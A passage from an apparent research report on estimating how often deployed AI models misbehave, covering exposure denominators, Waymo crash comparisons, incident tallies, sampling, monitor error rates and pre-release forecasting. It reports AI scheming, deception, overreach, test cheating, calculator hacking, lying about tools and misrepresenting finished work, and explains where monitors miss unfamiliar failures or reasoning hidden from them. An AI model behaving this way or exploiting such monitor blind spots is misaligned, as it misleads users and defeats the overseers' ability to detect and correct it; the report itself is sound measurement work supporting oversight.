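The new period's rate, weighted by the original mix, is still 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5. The table also includes two cases in which the model itself gets worse.

| Case | Chat rate | Agent rate | Agent share of turns | Pooled rate | Standardized rate (5% agent work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
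| Starting point | 10 | 200 | 5% | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| More agent work, same model | 10 | 200 | 15% | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| More agent work, worse agent | 10 | 300 | 15% | 53.5 | 24.5 |
| Less agent work, model worse at everything | 12 | 240 | 2% | 16.6 | 23.4 |

The last row shows the most dangerous case for a rate threshold. Both rates have risen by 20%, but the pooled rate has fallen by 15% because people use the agent less, so a trigger based on the pooled rate would not fire.

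The operator should choose the fixed mix before it sees the results, because the mix affects how much the standardized rate rises. When the agent rate goes from 200 to 300, the standardized rate increases by 26% if agent work has a weight of 5%, and by 39% if it has a weight of 15%. The separate rates don't depend on the mix, so the operator should publish them alongside any overall figure.

The pooled rate still matters after standardization. On the illustrative service, an increase in that rate from 19.5 to 38.5 means 385,000 incidents a day instead of 195,000, and the operator may well restrict agent work for that reason.

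Dividing use into only chat and agents is too coarse for a real service. A model may misbehave more in long conversations, in certain languages or with particular tools, so a change in the mix of chats can change the chat rate, just as a shift toward agents changes the pooled rate. Williams and colleagues suggest that new applications, world events, third-party tools, privacy updates and the seasons could cause such shifts. They found that the rate of a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might explain some of this. For the categories that changed most, the difference between models was larger.

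Dividing the traffic into smaller groups helps only up to a point, because each group contains fewer incidents and its rate becomes less certain. A new product has no earlier rate to compare with and no weight in a traffic mix that the operator fixed before the product existed, so it needs its own threshold until the operator revises the mix.

### Crashes per million miles

Self-driving cars have a more natural denominator than chatbots do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

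The benchmark is a standardized rate. Human drivers have 1.95 such crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet that drives mostly in San Francisco should have more crashes per mile than one in Phoenix. Multiplying the human rate in each city by Waymo's miles there gives a total of about 1,020 expected crashes, and Waymo had about 180. An AI developer can make the same comparison by applying the old model's rates to the new mix of use. In the example with 15% agent work, the expected and observed rates are both 38.5, so the model has done no worse than expected.

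Waymo also adjusts the benchmark within each city, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark can change even when human driving hasn't. The human figure fell from 3.91 in the Waymo edition with data to March 2026 to 3.77 in the edition with data to June. The fall came from changes in the city benchmarks rather than in the mix of cities, since applying March's city benchmarks to June's miles would give 3.96. San Francisco's benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71, probably in part because Waymo's cars had spread into areas with fewer crashes.

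Waymo can't adjust for every difference. Crashes are more common late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages that aren't broken down by time of day. Crash counts need adjusting as well as mileage, because companies report very minor contacts, while people often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison is available.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, addressed the mismatch by reading the crash reports. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix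 to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

An interviewee in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* said the analysis would be more credible if it did not come from Waymo. The IIHS study largely resolves that objection, although Waymo still supplied the mileage data.

In 2026, Impact NYC compared Waymo's cars with a different group of human drivers, New York's existing for-hire fleet. It claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes involving serious injury or death. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong. It does look doubtful, because Waymo reports 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the cities it serves. But that benchmark covers all drivers,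 not just New York's professional ones, and Waymo notes that no public, verifiable source has both crashes and miles for taxi and ride-hail drivers. The Waymo figure is also based on only about three crashes, so one more would raise it by about a third.

### Who can measure the exposure

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Regulators also stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so a later fall in reported crashes could reflect the new rule rather than safer cars.

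AI developers are in Waymo's position. They hold the logs, so they can count turns, tool calls and users of their own products, and outsiders depend on whatever they publish. That also leaves the developer free to pick a flattering denominator. Even a developer has only a partial view of three kinds of use:

- Products that other companies build through its API. The developer can count requests and tokens, but it may not know how many people use the product or how many requests go into one answer.
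- Customers with zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't store prompts and replies. It can still count requests for billing, but it can't go back later and look for misbehavior in them.
- Copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer may know the number of downloads, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

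The numerator and the denominator must cover the same traffic. Suppose 300 million of the illustrative service's 1 billion daily turns are unmonitored because they fall under zero-retention contracts, and a monitor finds 70,000 incidents in the other 700 million. The rate in the monitored turns is 10 per 100,000. Dividing by the full billion would give 7, which is the correct overall rate only if the unmonitored turns contained no incidents. If the operator believes the rate in those turns is between half and three times the monitored rate, its estimate of the overall rate is between 8.5 and 16 per 100,000.

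If nobody has counted the turns, the operator can estimate them from something it does count, such as tokens. Suppose its API customers use 2 trillion tokens a day. From logs that a few customers share, the operator estimates an average of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens per turn, which gives 200 million to 500 million turns a day. If customers report 10,000 incidents a day, the rate of reported incidents is 2 to 5 per 100,000 turns.

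Customers won't report everything. If audits suggest that they report between a quarter and a half of all incidents, the true number is between 20,000 and 40,000 a day. The lowest possible rate combines the fewest incidents with the most turns, and the highest does the reverse:

20,000 ÷ 500 million = 4 per 100,000 turns

40,000 ÷ 200 million = 20 per 100,000 turns

The range of 4 to 20 per 100,000 is too wide if the two errors are independent, because both are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Suppose each input's range is a 95% interval and is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that are multiplied or divided. The range for turns spans a factor of 2.5 and the range for incidents spans a factor of 2, so their half-widths on that scale are ln(2.5)/2 = 0.46 and ln(2)/2 = 0.35. Combined, they give √(0.46² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.57, or a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.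 The midpoint is √(4 × 20) ≈ 8.9, so the range narrows to about 5 to 16 per 100,000.

A threshold of 10 would fall inside either range, so the operator should state in advance whether it will act when the midpoint passes the threshold, when the top of the range does, or only when the whole range does.

A change in the rate can be easier to measure than its level. If the average turn stays the same length and customers report the same share of incidents, a doubling in reports per token means the rate has doubled, even if the operator is unsure whether it went from 5 to 10 or from 16 to 32. But a new agent product could easily double the tokens in a turn, and the operator would then have to estimate the average turn length again before comparing the two periods.

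### Incident tallies without a denominator

METR's online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR gives no figure for how much work the agents did.

METR's selection of incidents would distort a rate in any case. METR kept only the most interesting cases from its own tests, although it had identified more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It also included every individual incident that public documents described in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of those 24 incidents, including 13 for one model, Mythos Preview, so the count depends heavily on how much Anthropic chose to publish.

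A catalogue can still show what agents are capable of and how serious the known cases are. METR found elements of both deception and overreach (knowingly going beyond the task) in 25 cases. The agent took no effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had evaded monitoring would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

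A larger tally comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behavior, such as an agent openly disregarding an instruction. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, which a language model narrowed to 183,420 possible reports. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. The 895 reports that scored 5 or more described 698 separate incidents.

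Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the growth in possible reports of scheming (1.7-fold) and in negative posts about AI (1.3-fold). Incidents per possible report still rose 2.9-fold, and incidents per negative post rose 3.5-fold by their calculation (dividing the monthly totals gives 3.9). Growth in complaints about AI therefore doesn't account for the whole rise.

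Both counts measure how much people talk about AI rather than exposure, which is how much work agents did. If agent use had grown 4.9 times between the two months, and people had posted the same share of incidents, the rate of misbehavior would not have changed. The first comparison could also remove part of a real increase, because it divides by possible reports of scheming, which would become more common if scheming did.

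Better evidence in the posts could also raise the count. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that qualified. If users started attaching clearer screenshots, some reports that would once have scored 4 would have qualified. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could come from changes in the models, more use of agents, or more attention to good evidence.

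The total is an even weaker measure of how common such behavior is. At 3 billion messages a day, ChatGPT alone would have handled about 450 billion turns in those five months, so 698 incidents would be less than 0.0002 per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.2's measured rate for misrepresenting finished work was 256 per 100,000. The categories differ, but the gap is so large that public posts must capture only a tiny fraction of incidents.

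A sudden rise in posts is a good reason for a developer to search its own logs, where it can divide the incidents it finds by the number of agent tasks. Outsiders could estimate this rate more roughly if developers published monthly totals of agent tasks, which would reveal nothing about individual users.

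## How can a rare rate be measured from samples and imperfect monitors?

A developer can't read every conversation in its logs, so it labels a sample, usually with a monitor (an automated classifier, often another language model), and estimates the misbehavior rate from the turns the monitor flags. OpenAI's sample of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations is large by research standards, but the illustrative service handles that many turns in about a minute. The sample size limits how rare a misbehavior the developer can detect. When misbehavior is rare, the monitor's false alarms can far outnumber the real incidents.

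### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the developer picks n turns at random, labels them all correctly and finds no incidents. The true rate p may still be above zero. As with a day free of incidents, the chance of a clean sample is about e^(−np), which shrinks as p grows. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any rate high enough that a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

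e^(−np) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean turns in the sample | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 turns | Incidents a day at that bound, 1 billion turns |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 700,000 | 0.43 | 4,300 |
| 10 million | 0.03 | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.001 | 10 |

To show that a misbehavior occurs no more than once in 100 million turns, the developer would need to check 300 million turns, nearly a third of the service's daily traffic, and find no instance of it.

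Repeated tests of a single prompt have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A tester who samples ten answers will almost certainly never see it. Ten clean answers only show that the chance is below about 26%. (For samples this small, the 3/n shortcut is slightly too high.)

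If the sample contains incidents, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many there are. GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm comes from about 26 flagged turns. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, or 24,000 to 54,000 incidents a day on the illustrative service. Halving the width of that interval would require sampling about four times as many turns.

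### The detectable-incidence threshold

The rule of three suits a known misbehavior that the developer would recognize from one example. New kinds of misbehavior are harder to find because an auditor may need several examples to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues allowed for this in a prediction they registered before looking at GPT-5.4's production data. They predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur at or above a detectable-incidence threshold, the lowest true rate at which their sample would reveal the misbehavior with a stated confidence.

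They assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. If a type has true rate θ, a sample of N turns contains λ = Nθ occurrences on average. When occurrences are rare and independent, the chance of seeing fewer than ten is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

Williams and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new type, and assumed that there would be at most ten such types. The chance of missing at least one type can't exceed the sum of the chances for each, so they allowed each type 5% ÷ 10 = 0.5%. The expression above equals 0.5% when λ is about 20. With about 700,000 sampled turns, the threshold is therefore

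θ = 20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000 turns

The table shows how much each requirement raises the threshold.

| Requirement | Expected occurrences in the sample | Threshold, per 100,000 turns | Incidents a day, 1 billion turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 occurrence, 5% chance of a miss | 3.0 | 0.43 | 4,300 |
| At least 10 occurrences, 5% chance of a miss | 15.7 | 2.24 | 22,400 |
| At least 10 occurrences, 0.5% chance of a miss | 20.0 | 2.86 | 28,600 |

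The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new type of misbehavior. On the illustrative service, however, a new misbehavior just below the threshold could occur about 28,600 times a day without anyone noticing. This is unlikely, because 99.5% of samples would contain at least ten examples. At about 13,800 incidents a day, the chance that a sample contains fewer than ten rises to 50%.

These figures hold only if the auditors catch every type of misbehavior that occurs ten times or more. If they recognized only half of all occurrences and needed ten recognized examples, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000, or about 57,000 incidents a day. If they didn't recognize a type at all, no sample would be large enough. There is little evidence of how sensitive the audit is. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release, but they call this limited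 evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A monitor misses some real incidents and flags some harmless turns. Its sensitivity, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real incidents it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless turns it flags.

A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when the true rate of misbehavior is 10 per 100,000 turns. A million turns contain 100 incidents, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless turns, so only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags are real.

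| True rate, per 100,000 turns | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

When the true rate falls from 10 to 1 per 100,000, the total number of flags falls only from 109 to 101. A developer that treated every flag as an incident would overestimate the rate elevenfold at the higher rate and a hundredfold at the lower, and would barely notice that misbehavior had become ten times rarer.

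In a test where half the examples are misbehavior, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to compare 22 language models as monitors, pairing 1,505 examples of misbehavior with harmless responses to the same requests. Monitors that missed fewer incidents generally raised more false alarms. The pairs make monitors easier to compare, but the share of correct flags in a balanced test doesn't apply to live traffic.

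Flag rates in real services can be higher than 0.1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites an earlier classifier, built to stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), that refused 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, the illustrative service would refuse 3.8 million turns a day. Some refusals were presumably justified, so the false-positive rate was probably lower than 0.38%. But if a monitor wrongly flagged even a tenth of that share, it would produce 38 false flags per 100,000 turns, which is more than the number of real incidents if those occur 10 times per 100,000 turns.

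### Correcting the flagged share

If the developer knows both error rates, it can work back from the flags to the true rate. Flags come from real incidents and from harmless turns:

flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.109%, so p = (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000.

The correction works only if the false-positive rate is known almost exactly. If that rate drifts from 0.10% to 0.11%, which is one more wrong flag per 10,000 harmless turns, flags rise from 109 to 119 per 100,000. A developer that still subtracts 0.10% will estimate a true rate of 21 per 100,000, more than double the actual 10, although the model hasn't changed. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.09% instead, the estimate becomes −1 per 100,000, which is impossible. Errors in the sensitivity matter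 much less. If the developer assumed 90% and the sensitivity were really 80%, it would estimate 8.9 instead of 10.

Measuring a false-positive rate that precisely takes millions of labeled examples. In a test on 10,000 harmless turns, the monitor would wrongly flag about ten. That result is consistent with a false-positive rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected estimate could be from zero to 68 per 100,000. Narrowing the corrected estimate to within 2 per 100,000 would take about 12 million harmless turns with reliable labels.

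The uncertainty can be large even for common behavior. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applied the correction to language models that judged whether other models' answers endorsed authoritarian views. The intervals were calculated by repeatedly resampling both the answers and the human-labeled examples used to test the judges, so they include uncertainty about the judges' error rates. When DeepSeek V3.2 answered questionnaire items in its own words, its corrected rate was 16.7%, with an interval of 7.4% to 35.7%. Multiple-choice answers, which needed no judge, generally had much narrower intervals.

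### Human review of flagged and unflagged turns

People can avoid much of this problem by reviewing a random sample of the flags. If they check 1,000 flags in the example, they will find about 83 real incidents. The rate of detected incidents is then

flagged share × share of flags that are real = 109 × 0.083 ≈ 9 per 100,000

Dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives 10, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 12 if the sensitivity is right. Reviewing a thousand flags can therefore replace labeling about 12 million harmless turns.

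This estimate also holds if the false-positive rate drifts. If false flags increase and the total rises to 119 per 100,000, reviewers will find that only 7.6% of flags are real, and multiplying the two will still give 9 per 100,000. Reviewers need to keep sampling flags while the monitor runs, because the share they measured last month won't account for drift since then.

The reviewers must also be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags, they will add about 18 incidents to the 83 real ones and raise the estimate by 22%.

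Reviewing flagged turns doesn't measure how many incidents the monitor missed. The developer can look for missed incidents in unflagged turns, but they are extremely rare there. In the example, the monitor misses one incident per 100,000 turns, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged turns will almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, that result still allows up to 300 missed incidents per 100,000 turns, thirty times the true rate of all incidents. Even lowering the bound to 10 per 100,000 would require reviewing 30,000 unflagged turns and finding no incidents.

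### Sampling where incidents are likely

The developer can use its labels more efficiently by sampling suspicious turns more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups and draws a chosen number of turns from each.

Suppose the illustrative service has 100,000 incidents in a day, or 10 per 100,000 turns. A classifier that needs little compute marks 10 million of the day's billion turns as high-risk, and these contain 80,000 of the incidents. The operator can label at most 100,000 turns, and we assume for simplicity that its labels are correct.

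| | High-risk turns | Other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the day | 10 million | 990 million |
| Real incidents | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Turns labeled | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Incidents expected in the sample | 160 | 1.6 |
| Turns that each labeled turn represents | 500 | 12,375 |
| Estimated incidents in the day | 80,000 | 20,000 |

The sample contains about 162 incidents. Dividing these by the 100,000 sampled turns would give a rate of 162 per 100,000, which is sixteen times too high. The operator has to weight each incident by the number of turns it represents, which gives 160 × 500 + 1.6 × 12,375, or about 100,000 incidents, the correct total.

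A simple random sample of 100,000 turns would contain about ten incidents, and the estimated rate would have a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 3.2 per 100,000. The stratified sample reduces this to 1.7, which a simple random sample would need about 350,000 labeled turns to match. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where one extra incident in the sample raises the estimated rate by 1.2 per 100,000. The gain therefore depends on how few incidents the classifier puts in that group. The operator needs to keep sampling the low-risk group even if it rarely finds incidents there, because it would otherwise count those 20,000 incidents as zero.

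Pinterest has used a method of this kind every day for over a year, although it measures users' posts rather than a model's behavior. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected. A language model then labels the selected posts, and Pinterest weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability.

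The risk score is used only to select posts, not to judge whether they break the rules, and the formula gives every viewed post some chance of selection. If the score becomes less accurate, the estimate should therefore become less precise but not systematically wrong. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, Dobi and colleagues run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates agree within their statistical uncertainty. They also track the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give similar precision. It falls when a few posts have very large weights.

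This protects against errors in selection, but not in labeling. To check the labels, Pinterest compares the language model's labels with experts' labels before launch, then sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It prefers to monitor the labeler's error rates rather than build the correction formula into its main figure. That avoids the unstable subtraction but leaves false positives in the figure.

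OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models, with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation, according to OpenAI's alignment blog. A method like this can find more incidents for the same labeling effort. To estimate a rate from these incidents, a developer also has to know each conversation's chance of selection and weight it accordingly.

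Related methods estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and corrects the estimate for the change. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates on the most informative partly written answers. Estimating a service-wide rate also requires knowing how often users send such prompts.

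### Keeping the monitor comparable over time

A developer can prevent some drift by freezing the monitor's underlying model, its instructions and the score at which it flags a turn. Williams and colleagues fixed their graders' instructions in advance and used the same graders on simulated and real conversations.

A frozen monitor's false-positive rate can still change when traffic changes, because the rate is an average over all harmless turns. In an extreme example from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a safety classifier with a detector for unfamiliar conversations and set the combination to flag 1% of ordinary harmless chats. It flagged 98.4% of harmless chats translated into Swahili. Suppose a monitor with an overall false-positive rate of 0.10% flagged harmless Swahili turns at that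 same 98.4% rate. If those turns grew from none to one in 10,000, the overall rate would rise to about 0.11%, enough to double the corrected estimate in the earlier example.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili chats to the detector's training data cut its false-positive rate on such chats to 7.6%. But a fix like that changes the monitor, so the developer has to run the new version on old traffic before comparing flag rates.

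A change of monitor can make a rising flag rate look like a falling one. Suppose the old monitor flagged 109 turns per 100,000 last month and the new one flags 80 this month. If the new monitor flags only 70 per 100,000 when run on last month's traffic, the flag rate has risen by 14%. OpenAI had to make a similar adjustment to its tests on challenging prompts. Its graders had changed since GPT-5's original safety report, so Williams and colleagues recomputed the GPT-5 results before comparing them with those of later models.

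Rescoring requires old conversations, so a developer with a short retention period could instead run the old and new monitors on the same live traffic for a few weeks before the switch. The developer would learn how their flag rates differ on that traffic, but not how the new monitor would have labeled earlier traffic.

### How well monitors detect new kinds of misbehavior

A monitor may be less sensitive to new kinds of misbehavior than to familiar ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by training monitors on a deliberately narrow set of safety examples that left out seven kinds of failure. The table shows what share of each kind the monitors caught when set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. The last column gives results for the safety classifier combined with two detectors for unfamiliar text. All the monitors in the table were built on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model.

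| Kind of failure | Safety classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds included in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth) | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
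| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Average sensitivity across the seven withheld kinds is 31% for the classifier alone and 39% with both detectors. These percentages are not estimates for OpenAI's graders, because commercial monitors have been exposed to many more kinds of misbehavior and larger models did better in the same study. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar failures is still serious, because a developer that measured its monitor's sensitivity on known cases would have assumed 90.8% even for kinds that the monitor almost never caught.

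Training monitors on more kinds of misbehavior helps only partly. When Feng and colleagues trained monitors on six of the withheld kinds and tested them on the seventh, detection improved substantially for some kinds, such as scheming, but for most there was little improvement beyond what similar training examples could explain. Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor on 153,581 examples and also found that detection improved mainly for misbehavior similar to the training examples.

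The detectable-incidence threshold assumes perfect recall, which looks optimistic in this light. If an auditor recognized only 0.6% of the examples of a new type, a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 would rise to about 480 per 100,000, or 4.8 million incidents a day on the illustrative service. OpenAI's auditing process may be far better than that, but its sensitivity to an unfamiliar problem is hard to establish in advance.

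The benchmark also uses a false-positive rate of 1%, which is much higher than a service can tolerate. At that rate, the monitor would produce about 1,000 false flags per 100,000 turns. If the true rate of misbehavior were 10 per 100,000 turns, fewer than 1% of the flags would be real. The benchmark has only 2,160 ordinary harmless conversations, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about two false flags, too few to measure that rate reliably. A benchmark for live monitoring would need far more harmless conversations.

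### Misbehavior that leaves no trace

The correction formula can't account for incidents that nobody can recognize. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000, but half of the incidents leave no sign in the text. Human reviewers label those turns harmless, so the turns are left out of the set used to measure the monitor's sensitivity. The monitor still appears to catch 90% of incidents, and the corrected estimate is about 10 per 100,000. A larger sample would narrow the uncertainty range around that estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

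For example, a model might deliberately give poor advice that reads like an honest mistake. An agent might also take a series of steps that each look reasonable but serve a harmful purpose. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can recognize such a plan before the agent does anything openly wrong. It scores them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Three specialized safety classifiers scored between 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.91 for people. Half the examples were harmful, so flagging everything would have scored 0.67. Some general-purpose language models did much better than the specialized classifiers, which suggests that the early steps contain usable clues. Even a better monitor can't detect misbehavior that leaves no such clues.

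OpenAI's graders for deception also rely on the model's chain of thought. If a new model fabricated facts as often as GPT-5.4 but its reasoning showed no doubt in half of those cases, the measured rate would fall from 322 to 161 per 100,000 even though the model was no more honest. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less legibly, skip key steps or learn to obscure their intent.

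They also tested graders without access to the chain of thought. When these graders used public conversations to predict OpenAI's production rates for deception and similar categories, their estimates were off by an average factor of 3.1, compared with 2.5 for graders with access. The difference was not statistically significant. That is mildly encouraging for outside researchers, but the production rates came from graders that could read the reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much misbehavior would go undetected if the reasoning stopped revealing it.

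For some categories, a developer can check the reply against other records. If a model claims that a search returned a certain result, the tool's log shows whether it did. For fabricated facts, people could check random samples of factual statements. If the measured rate of fabricated facts halved but the share of false statements in these samples stayed the same, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model's reasoning had become less candid.

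## Can the rate be forecast before release?

A rate threshold depends on an expected rate, but a new model has no record of use. If the operator of the illustrative service promises to investigate any misbehavior that exceeds three times its background rate, it needs an estimate of that rate on launch day. Measuring the rate over the first few weeks instead would leave the service without a threshold just when faults in the new model were first appearing, and the operator could set the threshold to suit whatever rate it found.

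The easiest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This forecast is often nearly right, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it is more accurate.

### How deployment simulation works

In deployment simulation, a developer replays past users' conversations with an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

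1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the monitor for each one.
5. Use the share of replies that each monitor flags as the forecast.
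6. After release, run the same monitors on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The method simulates one reply at a time. The earlier part of each conversation still comes from the old model, so the simulation can't show how users would have reacted to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Real conversations also contain few signs that the model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as evaluations, about the same share as for real ones.

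### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the same 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations they used to get the production rates. Starting from GPT-5, they forecast rates in 20 categories for each of three later releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect.

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

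The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the tests 7 times. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the tests could not predict a change because every model had a perfect score. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the tests in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the tests 16 times.

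Predicting the rate itself is harder. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple alternative of using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's observed rate | Simulation off by | GPT-5.2's rate off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
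| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking. The operator of the illustrative service would have expected 17,000 incidents a day and had 352,000. An audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this behavior before GPT-5.1's release, but predicting how often a behavior will occur is much harder than discovering it.

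Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by a factor of more than 1.5, and none was too high by that much. A developer that trusted the forecasts would have underestimated the rate of misbehavior in those nine categories.

### No overall gain over the previous model's rate

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast its rates better than the previous model's rate would. It did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66).

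The score measured how unlikely the observed count was under each forecast, so errors in common categories mattered most. Fabricated facts hurt the simulation's score more than any other category. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better than the other method, mostly because its forecast for lying about tools was accurate. The result depends heavily on a few categories and doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

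The simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The comparison in the 11 categories also favors the simulation, because they were chosen for changes large enough that the previous rate is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

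Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the production results. They later found two mistakes that had favored the simulation. One was in the estimates based on Challenging Prompts. The other was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had put at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

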